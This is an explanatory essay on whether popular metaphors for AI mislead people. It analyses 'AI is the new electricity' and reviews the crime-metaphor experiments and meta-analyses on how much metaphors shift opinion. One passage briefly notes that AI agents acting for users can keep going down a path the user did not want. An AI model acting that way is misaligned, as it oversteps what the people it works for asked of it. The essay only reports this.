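# Do popular metaphors for AI mislead the public and policymakers?

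## What would it mean for a metaphor to mislead?

People tend to explain AI by comparing it to something familiar. They call a chatbot an assistant and the software behind it a brain. They describe a model that finds security flaws as a burglar trying every door, and the competition between the United States and China as an arms race. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the research institute LawAI, collects 55 such comparisons from expert, political and public debate. They range from "stochastic parrot" to "god-like AI", and no system could resemble all of them at once.

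Many researchers and commentators believe that these comparisons do harm. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the words people use for computer systems distort their understanding, misdirect public worry and "derail legal and policy frameworks". Sinha's main example is "hallucination", the usual word for a falsehood that a chatbot makes up. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. Sinha argues that a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which writes text by predicting it piece by piece) perceives nothing and produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. The word therefore makes a built-in unreliability look like a temporary fault.

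Others make claims similar to Sinha's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that phrases such as "AI thinks" can mislead the public and even scientists. An article in The Conversation (2026) blames pictures of brains and humanoid robots for inflated hopes and a poorer public debate. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the name of the field itself, arguing that it began as a marketing term in a grant proposal and now lumps together protein-folding programs, chess engines and chatbots. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) makes the milder claim that words like "reward" and "learning" can serve researchers well but mislead when they enter public debate.

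If Sinha is right about "hallucination", the word describes a language model badly. That would not show that anyone who hears it thinks a chatbot has perceptions, since people can talk of the sunrise without believing that the sun goes round the earth. Nor would it show that the word changes their views on regulation, or changes them for the worse. Supporting those claims takes evidence about what people think.

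Plain descriptions can also mislead. Sinha calls a language model a probabilistic text-prediction engine, and the article in The Conversation suggests saying "complex information processing" in place of "AI". But LawAI lists "pattern-matcher" among its 55 comparisons, alongside "autocomplete on steroids", because it draws attention to mimicry, missing understanding and fundamental limits. Someone who infers from that description that such a system will never manage difficult work may be wrong.

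### Source, target, entailment, frame

A few terms make the charge easier to examine. The *source* of a metaphor is the familiar thing that the speaker borrows from, such as a burglar. The *target* is the thing the speaker wants to describe, here an AI system. An *entailment* is a conclusion that holds of the source and that people are apt to carry over to the target: burglars mean harm, so perhaps the AI system does too. No speaker intends every entailment. (Burglars also leave fingerprints.)

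A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some causes, judgments or remedies over others. This definition follows the communication scholar Robert Entman, who describes framing, in a passage quoted in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, as selecting parts of a perceived situation and making them prominent in a text. De Vreese and Lecheler point out in *Framing Theory* that whatever a frame does not stress recedes into the background. A metaphor nearly always frames the issue it describes, though many frames contain no metaphor.

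It also matters how much of a message the metaphor takes up. A *word-level metaphor* changes only a few words of a text, as when a reporter writes "arms race" instead of "competition". A *concept-level metaphor* organises the whole message, with or without metaphorical words. For example, election coverage that dwells on who is ahead in the polls treats the election as a race even if it never uses words like "race" or "run".

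### A worked example: AI is the new electricity

In 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, told an audience at Stanford that AI would do what electricity had done a century earlier. He meant that he had a hard time thinking of an industry that AI would not transform within several years (Lynch, 2017). The comparison has since taken on other meanings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in March 2026 that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water, and that people would buy it "from us on a meter" (Dellinger, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*).

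Ng used the metaphor to suggest that AI would have broad uses, and that implication holds. Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if it finds uses across industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) judges that AI meets all three criteria. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, agree, and cite an estimate that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80 percent of American workers. The metaphor also has a less cheerful implication that holds, which is that such a technology reaches some people long before others. Cities had electric power decades before farms did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts AI use at over half the working-age population in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and at under a tenth in many poorer countries.

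Some of the metaphor's other implications fail, including that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, notes that electricity took more than 30 years to get from the cities to farm households, whereas the share of American employees using AI at work doubled in two years, from 20 to 40 percent. Esposito and Zhang count the years from each technology's first usable product, which they take to be the Niagara transmission line of 1896 for electricity and GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, for AI. By the fifth and sixth years, 39 to 45 percent of American adults were using generative AI. Electric service took 26 years to reach that share of households. The contrast is weaker inside firms. About 24 percent of American businesses with employees used AI by October 2026, and electric motors supplied a tenth of factory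 power eight years after Niagara, though a share of businesses is not directly comparable to a share of power.

Comparing AI to electricity also suggests that AI is inert, which is no longer true. Electric current powers whatever someone plugs in, but it doesn't choose the next step. AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and *AIs as Modern Genies* describes them browsing the web, buying things, sending email and moving money in pursuit of a goal over many steps. They can fail by continuing down a path the user did not want. AI systems may or may not come to pursue goals of their own. *The Resource Frame* argues that people expect them to because every intelligence people have met evolved biologically, and that this expectation may be a poor guide to machines. The electricity comparison therefore omits agents' ability to choose steps toward a goal, while the rival picture of AI as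 a creature may wrongly suggest that AI will develop goals of its own.

We don't yet know whether the metaphor's most valuable entailment is true. Factory owners who only swapped their old power source for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came later, once firms had redesigned their buildings and production around the new motors. If AI follows the same course, we should expect modest results like today's before a boom. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on usage records from OpenAI's product for businesses, cautions against equating rapid adoption with a transformation of productivity. Esposito and Zhang found that, through the first quarter of 2026, the industries most exposed to language models had neither created more jobs through new workplaces nor lost more at existing ones than their peers. Their model predicts this result if AI's efficiency gain spreads over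 seven years, since paid hours would then fall by only about 0.23 percent. But the same flat figures would appear if AI had no effect on payrolls at all.

A metaphor's entailment can also become more or less accurate over time. In the same 2017 talk, Ng complained that a company could not just download an AI package and use it, because AI needed tailoring to each business. By 2025, Anthropic was attributing AI's fast adoption partly to people being able to use it by typing or speaking, without special training. AI had become more like household electricity, at least in ease of use, than it was when Ng made the comparison.

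### Three ways to mislead

The most obvious way for a metaphor to mislead is to cause a false belief. For example, a school board member might hear that AI is the new electricity and wrongly conclude from this that most families will not encounter it for another twenty years.

A metaphor can also mislead someone who believes nothing false, by giving a true feature too much or too little weight. For example, "black box" correctly describes many AI systems as opaque, but LawAI observes that the phrase can play down the human decisions and value judgments behind a system. Someone may know that people built the system and still forget them when deciding who should answer for its errors.

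Finally, a metaphor can lead policymakers to overlook an option. Officials who call AI systems "products" will naturally turn to product-safety law, which LawAI warns fails to address risks that arise while a system is still under development. They may never consider rules for the development stage, even if they don't think those risks are small.

Comparing AI to electricity shows how hard it is to predict which option a metaphor will hide. Altman's image of metered AI draws attention to supply and price, and a listener might well forget about safety rules. In *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, a newspaper column prompted by another of Altman's uses of the comparison, Ridyard (2026) points out that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols. The same comparison can suggest nearly opposite lessons, so one has to find out which implications an actual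 audience draws.

### Why a change of mind is not yet a mistake

Suppose that people who have just read that AI is "the new electricity" want more public money for data centres than people who have not. That difference alone doesn't show that the metaphor misled them. How much to spend depends partly on facts and partly on values, and two people with the same facts may reasonably disagree. The phrase may even have reminded its readers of a real benefit, in which case the people who never saw it are less well informed.

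Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are unusually candid about this mixture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that places AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They say their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Critics can check the description against existing systems, and they can check the prediction, which is that the transformative effects will take decades, against events. The prescription is that people should treat AI as a tool they can control without drastic policy measures. It would lose support if the description or the prediction proved false, but measurements alone could not settle it.

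LawAI holds that a metaphor cannot in some sense be "wrong", only more or less suitable to a purpose. That seems right about a metaphor as a whole, since nothing could refute the bare sentence "AI is the new electricity". But people reason from what a metaphor implies, and those implications can be wrong. LawAI acknowledges this when it warns of analogies that attribute to a technology characteristics it does not have.

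To show that a metaphor misleads, a critic therefore needs an *accuracy standard*, meaning independent facts to compare people's beliefs against. If the metaphor gives people a false belief, the standard is the fact itself. If it leads them to give a feature too much or too little weight, the standard is some measure of how much that feature matters to the question at hand. If it keeps them from seeing an option, the standard is a list of the options that actually exist. Without a standard, a critic can show only that the metaphor is odd or influential.

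Whether AI has spread faster than the internet did depends on when the count starts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 and concludes that in the United States it has. Esposito and Zhang count from GPT-2, nearly four years earlier, and find that 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in mid-2026, about the level the internet had reached at the same age. Both comparisons are sound, so a survey that asked the public this question would have to specify a start date before it could mark answers right or wrong.

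### How to tell whether a metaphor moves people

Researchers can ask whether a metaphor changes people's beliefs, attitudes or intentions. A *belief* is what someone takes to be true ("AI will reach most workplaces within five years"), an *attitude* is what someone favours ("the government should subsidise it"), and an *intention* is what someone plans to do ("I will sign up for a course"). Only beliefs can be straightforwardly true or false. A metaphor might change any one of the three without changing the others, so experiments measure them separately.

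To test whether a metaphor changes opinions, experimenters use *random assignment*, which means that chance decides who reads which text. Simply comparing people who call AI the new electricity with people who do not would be unreliable, because optimists may like the phrase to begin with. Given enough participants, randomly assigned groups start out alike on average in age, politics and earlier opinions of AI, so a later difference in their answers comes from the text, apart from chance variation. A *control group* provides the baseline, usually by reading the same text without the metaphor. Without a control group, if one group read about electricity and the other about burglars, a gap between them would show that the metaphors differ in effect, but not which of them had changed anyone's opinion.

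The usual measure of the gap is *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average:

d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose support for a subsidy, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 55 among people who read the metaphor and 50 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 25. Then d is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read the metaphor will be more supportive than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect. Because d measures only how much opinion changed, the accuracy standard is needed to judge whether the change was an improvement.

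A metaphor could also affect *calibration*, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. About 80 percent of the statements that a well-calibrated person holds with 80 percent confidence are true. A vivid comparison could make people surer of their answers without changing the answers, which is harmful if the answers were poor. By extension, a policy attitude is well calibrated when it follows from well-calibrated beliefs.

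Judging comparisons of AI to a burglar or an inspector requires a standard from computer security, the *offense-defense balance*, which is how far conditions, including technology, favour attackers or defenders. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that makes it less secure, an *exploit* is a working way to use the flaw, and a *patch* is a fix for it. LawAI notes that disclosing software vulnerabilities has traditionally favoured defenders, but that nobody can assume the same of AI research, because the weaknesses that AI exploits may lie in society and be far harder to patch.

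Any metaphor for AI raises three questions: whether it is accurate, whether it changes people's views, and whether it brings those views closer to the facts or further from them. The answer to one does not settle the others. An inaccurate metaphor may change nobody's views, or may even bring people closer to the truth if their earlier views were less accurate than the metaphor. An accurate metaphor can still do harm when its audience focuses on the wrong implication.

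## How much do metaphors change political opinions?

The most disputed evidence that metaphors change political opinions comes from an experiment about crime in an invented city. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report about crime in Addison. The report opened by calling crime a wild beast preying on the city for half the students, and a virus infecting the city for the other half. Further down, crime was "lurking in" every neighbourhood in the beast version and "plaguing" every neighbourhood in the virus version. The rest was identical, including figures that showed crimes rising from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders rising from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote down what they thought Addison should do.

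The two psychologists had asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild animal. Those who imagined an animal wanted to hunt it down and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. If people reason about crime in the same way, those who read about a beast should favor police and prisons, and those who read about a virus should favor schools, jobs and other social reforms. Of the students who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. Hardly any of them noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, most students pointed to the crime statistics, and only 3 percent pointed to the metaphor.

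In a second experiment, with 253 Americans recruited online, the two reports differed by only one word. One said "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and the other replaced "beast" with "virus". The gap barely shrank: 71 percent of those who read "beast" favoured enforcement, compared with 54 percent of those who read "virus".

Other experiments in the series looked at how the word had its effect. When people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, support for enforcement was nearly the same in both groups (64 and 65 percent). Apparently the word matters only when people apply it to crime. In another version, participants chose one issue to investigate before advising the city, and 40 percent of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, against 22 percent of the virus group. The effect disappeared when the metaphor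 came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what follows.

Party divided people more than metaphor did in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's later work, although their earlier results had suggested that a single word could matter more. In the earlier work, the metaphors moved answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from other participants by only about 8. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, 939 people read the one-word version and picked the best policy from a list, which is closer to what voters do than inventing a policy. Enforcement was the choice of 42 percent of the beast group and 31 percent of the virus group, a gap of 11 points. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was 23 points.

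The 2013 experiments did strengthen the claim that metaphors influence people without their noticing. In two of them, the researchers asked people to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison", and fewer than half could. Those who had forgotten the metaphor chose policies that matched it about as often as those who remembered it (56 and 54 percent). Republicans didn't seem to respond to the metaphor, perhaps because many had already made up their minds about crime.

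### Four experiments that found no effect

All these experiments compared one metaphor with another, and none had a control group that read a report without a metaphor. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that called crime simply "a problem". They also suspected that other phrases in the report were strengthening the metaphor's effect. Participants read, for example, that Addison had once been "in good shape" and that its "defense systems" had since weakened, which fits either an animal attack or an infection. So they wrote each version with and without these phrases.

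Steen and colleagues ran the experiment four times, once in the Netherlands and three times in the United States, and the metaphor made no detectable difference in any of them. The first three had about 250 participants each. They calculated that this gave them a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small one, so they made the fourth much larger, with 1,026 people in the final analysis. In that experiment, 53 percent of those who read about a beast chose enforcement first, compared with 55 percent of those who read about a virus and 56 percent of those who read about a problem. The supporting phrases made no detectable difference either.

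Something else did move people. In two of the experiments participants ranked the policies before reading as well as after, and their support for enforcement rose whichever version they had read. In the first American experiment it went from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, or about half a standard deviation. Simply reading that crime is rising may do more than any metaphor for it. (The comparison is not perfect, since the earlier question concerned the ten largest American cities and the later one concerned Addison.)

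### The argument over neighbourhood watch

A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They argued that their critics had misclassified one of the five policies on the list, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the 2013 paper had. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), 35 raters had placed it at 59 in 2011, but 242 new raters placed it at 37 in 2014. Ratings of the other four policies hardly changed.

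Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined 350 participants from their critics' largest experiment with 526 new ones. Under the old classification, the virus group was significantly more likely than the beast group to choose enforcement, the reverse of the original finding. Counting neighbourhood watch as reform restored the original pattern, with 34.0 percent of the beast group and 29.6 percent of the virus group choosing enforcement.

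The new classification is reasonable, because independent raters supplied it, but the effect is fragile if reclassifying one policy out of five reverses its direction. A simple check using the paper's counts shows that if the metaphors made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 34.0 against 29.6 about 16 percent of the time. Researchers normally want that figure (the *p-value*) to be below 5 percent. The gap met that standard only in a statistical model that also accounted for age, sex, party and which experiment people had been in. Responses to individual policies did not always match the prediction either. Welfare and job creation, about as clear a case of social reform as the list contained, appealed to 24 percent of the beast group and only 18 percent of the virus group.

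Another experiment avoided the problem by giving 521 people only two options, more street patrols or better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of the beast group and 53.4 percent of the virus group. This is better evidence that the metaphor had some effect, though the gap is less than half as large as the one that started the debate.

The reply also objected to using "problem" as the control word. A separate group of raters thought "problem" made crime sound much less severe (58 out of 100) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78). "Horrific problem" sounded as severe as the metaphors, but people found it a far more ordinary phrase. Replacing a metaphor with a plain word therefore changes several things at once, so any resulting difference might not be due to metaphor as such.

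This is a good objection to using "problem" to isolate what is special about metaphor. It is a weaker objection if we want to know what difference a writer makes by choosing "beast" over the word most people would have used, because then the ordinary word is the right comparison. Thibodeau and Boroditsky acknowledge that, without a control, their experiments show that the two metaphors have different effects, but not how either one changes the opinions people would otherwise have held.

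### A German replication, and what the dispute settled

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment, with its open question and longer metaphors. Of the 115 participants, nearly all students, 30 gave answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. Among the rest, 43 percent of the beast group favoured enforcement, compared with 24 percent of the virus group.

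Christmann and Göhring call this a successful replication, which overstates the evidence. Their p-value of 0.034 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test gives 0.068. When they included the mixed answers, splitting them between the categories as the original study had done, the difference was no longer significant. The sample was so small that the result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a large one.

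The table compares the experiments, except those that detached the word from the report or moved it to the end. The last column gives each gap as Cohen's d, using a standard formula (the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, multiplied by 0.55).

| Experiment | Answers compared | Beast: enforcement | Virus: enforcement | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, students propose a remedy | 455 | 74% | 56% | 0.42 |
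| 2011, one-word metaphor | 246 | 71% | 54% | 0.40 |
| 2011, choose an issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% | 0.47 |
| 2013, choose from a list of policies | 939 | 42% | 31% | 0.26 |
| 2014, largest of the four critical experiments | 697 | 53% | 55% | −0.05 |
| 2015, choose between two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% | 0.17 |
| 2016, German students, mixed answers left out | 85 | 43% | 24% | 0.47 |

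The largest effects come from the smaller experiments and from those with open-ended questions, where the researchers had to categorize the answers. When people chose from a list of policies, the effect ranged from zero to about a quarter of a standard deviation. These figures measure the difference in opinion between two metaphors that push people in opposite directions. If their effects are equally strong, each metaphor shifts opinion by half that amount.

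The two-option experiment suggests that "beast" and "virus" have some effect, though the dispute did not settle the question. The dispute did make the 18-point swing of 2011 look like a poor guide to the usual effect of a single word. It also showed how much the results depend on choices that readers of a headline result never see, such as whether to count neighbourhood watch as policing.

### What 91 experiments show on average

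A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. One published in 2019 covered political metaphors in general, not just crime as a beast or a virus, and pooled 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. It included only experiments that compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one, so it left out the famous 2011 study. The average effect was d = 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.07 to 0.14.

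If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that the average person who read the metaphor would be more inclined towards the view it suggests than about 54% of the people who read the plain message. If the metaphor had no effect, that figure would be 50%. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the shift is less than three points.

The average conceals a difference between beliefs and attitudes:

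| What the experiments measured | Studies | d | Average reader moves from the 50th percentile to about the |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 91 | 0.11 | 54th |
| Beliefs | 23 | 0.29 | 61st |
| Attitudes | 79 | 0.10 | 54th |
| Intentions | 10 | 0.10 (not significant) | 54th |

Metaphors appear to change what people believe more than what they favour. This makes sense because someone can come to see a problem as more threatening and still dislike the proposed remedy. But the estimate for beliefs is much less certain than the one for attitudes, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.46. "Beliefs" here also include judgments of blame and threat, which are not always plainly true or false. The averages also don't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate, which would require asking questions with right answers.

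The best estimate for intentions is the same as for attitudes, but with only ten studies it is too imprecise to rule out zero. So we have no good evidence either way on whether metaphors change what people plan to do. None of the 91 experiments measured what people actually did.

### Words and concepts

The meta-analysis also found that concept-level metaphors had a larger average effect than word-level ones. The 55 word-level experiments, which changed only a few words, had an average effect of 0.04, enough to move the average reader from the 50th percentile to between the 51st and 52nd. The 36 concept-level experiments averaged 0.22, enough to move the average reader to about the 59th.

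The figure of 0.22 measures what happens when a comparison organises a whole message, and we don't know how much of that effect to credit to the comparison itself. In a typical concept-level experiment, some people read election coverage about the candidates' tactics for winning, and others read coverage about their policies. The researchers count the first as metaphorical because it treats politics as a military campaign. But the two articles also contain different information, and reading several paragraphs about politicians scheming for votes gives people reason to feel more cynical whether or not the coverage is metaphorical. The classification was also fairly broad, since it depended on whether the name of a frame, such as "game" or "conflict", had a more concrete basic meaning in the dictionary.

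A word-level experiment isolates the metaphor much better, and there the effect on attitudes is close to zero (0.03). But in the 16 experiments that measured beliefs, word-level metaphors had an average effect of 0.27, close to the 0.33 for concept-level metaphors. If that holds up, a critic of loaded words should worry more that they will change what people believe about the situation than that they will change people's votes on a policy. However, the confidence interval for the 0.27 runs from 0.06 to 0.48, so the true effect could be tiny.

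Topic mattered only for concept-level metaphors, which had about half as much effect in experiments on science and education (0.11) as in experiments on other topics (0.23). The meta-analysis counted the climate debate as science, and AI would presumably count as science too.

### Could the true effect be smaller?

Journals prefer striking results, so a meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if experiments with weak results go unpublished. The 2019 meta-analysis included dissertations and conference papers to limit this bias, then tested for it in several ways.

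Smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, as we would expect if small experiments were published only when they found something. The average effect was 0.13 in experiments published in journals and 0.05 in those published elsewhere. The second figure was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two groups also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Other checks found little sign of bias. One method for estimating how many unpublished studies are missing found only one, and including it left the average at 0.11. The p-values also showed no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result. Overall, 0.11 is more likely to be too high than too low.

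We should expect some replications to succeed and others to fail even if the true effect never changes, because experiments of the usual size will often miss an effect this small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.11, an experiment needs about 1,300 people in each of two groups. For a d of 0.04, it needs nearly 10,000 in each. The experiments in the meta-analysis had 382 participants on average. Even the largest of the four critical crime experiments, with about 350 people per metaphor, had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.11.

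However, about 69 percent of the variation among the experiments' results came from real differences in effect rather than chance, so some metaphors in some settings change opinions considerably more than the average, while others do nothing or backfire. Prior knowledge may be part of the reason. Christmann and Göhring report that in another of their studies, metaphors for the refugee crisis and other current issues in Germany influenced only people who knew little about those issues.

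### How this compares with earlier work and with framing in general

Two earlier meta-analyses also put the average effect at a d between 0.1 and 0.2. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor: A Meta-Analysis* (2002) covered experiments from before 2000, on political and other topics, and found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes, equivalent to a d of about 0.14. The other covered studies from 2001 to 2015 and found a correlation of 0.09, or a d of about 0.18.

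The 2002 meta-analysis also found that the correlation rose to 0.42 when the message used a single, novel metaphor for a familiar subject, introduced it early and did not extend it. That is equivalent to a d of more than 0.9, which would move the average reader past the 80th percentile. "Crime is a beast" fits these conditions rather well, since the subject is familiar, the metaphor comes in the first sentence, and raters found it an unusual way to talk about crime. Yet no experiment with that sentence has produced a d close to 0.9, and the largest found no effect. The figure of 0.42 probably depends heavily on a small number of favourable studies.

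Framing without metaphor seems to be stronger. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on all kinds of political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes. A frame can bring in new considerations, for instance by presenting a rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety, whereas changing a word usually adds no argument. But Amsalem and Zoizner found negligible effects on behaviour, and only small effects when people heard competing frames. People following a real political controversy usually hear both competing frames and competing metaphors.

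Even a shift as small as 0.11 standard deviations could decide most close votes, because it would raise support from 50 percent to roughly 54 percent. That estimate assumes that everyone hears the metaphor, that nobody hears a rival one and that the effect lasts until polling day, though most experiments measure opinion minutes after people finish reading.

### Why some scholars report much stronger effects

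These numbers will seem low to readers of scholarly analyses of political language, which often describe metaphors as powerful. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, compared 45 studies by text analysts, who examine real speeches and news reports alongside events in the world, with 64 studies that recorded how people responded to a metaphor, nearly all of them experiments. The text analysts typically reported strong effects in the direction the metaphor implied, while the experimenters found weaker and less consistent effects.

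Part of the explanation is that the two groups study different metaphors. Text analysts tend to choose harsh, extreme ones from real life, such as calling political adversaries parasites. By the review's count, 11 of the 67 frames that text analysts studied combined metaphor with exaggeration, compared with 2 of the 139 that experimenters studied. Calling people parasites may well change opinions more than calling crime a virus does.

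The larger difference between text analysts and experimenters is in what they count as an effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention that Ronald Reagan declared a war on drugs in the 1980s and that the American imprisonment rate has since more than quadrupled. A text analyst might conclude that the metaphor had enormous consequences. But a government that already wanted longer sentences would have had reason to choose the language of war, and would probably have passed much the same laws without it. We can't observe what would have happened if Reagan had called drugs an epidemic instead. Experimenters try to supply that kind of comparison, because without it a strong effect and no effect can look the same.

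Text analysts, in turn, fairly object that experiments are artificial. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* reports their complaint that experimenters use carefully constructed snippets, without social context, about situations that do not exist. Participants have no personal ties to an invented city like Addison, for example. A more serious problem is that participants meet the metaphor once, while people in real life may hear the same one for years. Small effects could add up, especially if a metaphor leads people to look for information that fits it, as in the 2011 experiment where participants chose an issue to investigate.

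*How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015) tested whether a metaphor has more influence when it is repeated within a crime report. In two experiments, 715 people read reports that extended the metaphor over different numbers of sentences. Those who read the most metaphorical reports were expected to rate the policies that matched the metaphor as most effective, but the evidence for this was weak. In one experiment the ratings leaned the expected way once the researchers accounted for political affiliation, and in the other they leaned towards policies that did *not* match. A few extra sentences are far less exposure than a decade of headlines, so the claim that metaphors build up their influence over years remains largely untested.

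## Can a metaphor cause errors on questions that have right answers?

In the crime experiments, people said which policies they preferred, and preferences have no right answers. A smaller group of studies used questions with known answers, mostly about physical systems, so they come closer to testing whether a metaphor misleads.

In *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022) gave a comprehension quiz to 331 Americans who had read an invented opinion piece about a conflict between two invented countries. Depending on the version, the piece said the whole region risked being "trapped", "entangled" or simply "involved" in war. The three groups answered 80, 79 and 80 percent of the questions correctly, so the metaphors did not stop readers from taking in the facts. But the quiz asked about details such as whether the two countries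 shared a border, and picturing war as a trap gives readers no reason to get that wrong. If metaphors cause errors, they should do so when people have to work out something the text doesn't state.

### Electricity as water, electricity as a crowd

In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) used electric circuit problems, which have right answers, to test whether people reason with metaphors or only borrow their words. Beginners tend to picture current either as water flowing through pipes or as a crowd moving through passages. In the water picture, a battery is a pump or a raised reservoir, and a resistor (a component that impedes the current) is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the crowd picture, a resistor is a gate.

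The problems depend on Ohm's law, under which current equals voltage divided by resistance. Voltage is roughly how hard the battery pushes. A 6-volt battery connected to a 3-ohm resistor therefore produces a current of 2 amps.

When a second 6-volt battery is added in parallel, or side by side with the first, the voltage stays at 6 volts and the current stays at 2 amps, though the batteries last longer. Many beginners expect two batteries to push twice as hard and produce 4 amps. Someone who pictures batteries as reservoirs can see why the current doesn't change, because water pressure depends on the height of the water, and a second tank at the same level adds water without adding height. The crowd picture is little help here because nothing in a crowd corresponds well to a battery.

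Adding a second 3-ohm resistor in parallel to the one-battery circuit gives the current two paths. Each resistor gets the full 6 volts and carries 2 amps, for a total of 4 amps. This is easy to see if you picture a crowd passing through gates, because two gates side by side let through twice as many people as one. People who picture water tend to see a second obstruction and expect less current. One person whom Gentner and Gentner interviewed made this mistake, then got the answer right after the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd.

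Gentner and Gentner predicted that people who pictured electricity as water would do better on problems about batteries, and that people who pictured it as a crowd would do better on problems about resistors. In their first experiment, 36 students who knew little physics solved four circuit problems and then described how they had been thinking about electricity. The analysis included only students who had used one picture throughout, and those who pictured water also had to understand how reservoirs behave. That left seven students with the water picture and eight with the crowd picture, and their scores fitted the prediction.

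The study had only fifteen participants. The paper reports the result as significant at the 5 percent level, but the published test statistic (F = 4.53, with 1 and 13 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.053, just above the threshold. The students also chose their own pictures, so some other difference between them could explain both their choices and their answers.

The second experiment addressed the problem of choice by teaching each of 18 students a single picture. Some learned about reservoirs, some about pumps, and some about a crowd of mice running through gates while a loudspeaker shouted encouragement. When asked about parallel resistors, the mouse group answered 93 percent of the time that the current would be the same as or higher than with one resistor, compared with 63 percent for the two water groups combined. This scoring is generous because "the same" is a wrong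 answer. In a separate task where only "more" counted as right, the figures were 71 percent for mice, 50 for pumps and 40 for reservoirs, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

The prediction about batteries failed. In one task, the reservoir group was expected to do best on the parallel-battery questions but got only 20 percent right, while the mouse group got 86 percent. Gentner and Gentner found a likely reason when they tested the students on water itself. The reservoir group answered only 35 percent of those questions correctly, so they probably didn't know enough about reservoirs to apply the comparison to batteries.

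### Predicting the error in advance

Errors should occur where the source of a metaphor differs from its target, so we can try to predict them before running an experiment. The circuit problems suggest that we also need to know what people believe about the source. In the resistor problem, real water behaves like current, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one. People go wrong because they think of narrow pipes as obstacles. Comparing how water and current actually behave would not have predicted this error.

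Many mismatches are harmless. For example, people don't conclude from the water analogy that electricity is wet. According to the theory Gentner and Gentner were testing, people mostly carry over relations between things, especially relations that belong to a chain of causes, rather than the things' qualities. If someone compares an atom to the solar system, we infer that the nucleus is heavier than the electrons, because the sun's greater mass helps explain why the planets orbit it, but we don't infer that the nucleus is hotter, because the sun's heat doesn't help explain the orbits.

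To predict whether a metaphor will cause an error on a particular question, we can find the relation in the source that an ordinary person would use to answer it, then check whether that relation also holds in the target.

Home heating is a good test of this method. Many people think of a thermostat as a valve, like a tap or a car's accelerator. Opening a valve further increases the flow, but a typical thermostat only switches the furnace on and off. The furnace produces heat at a constant rate. So we would expect people who think of the thermostat as a valve to turn the dial well past the temperature they want, hoping to warm a cold house faster.

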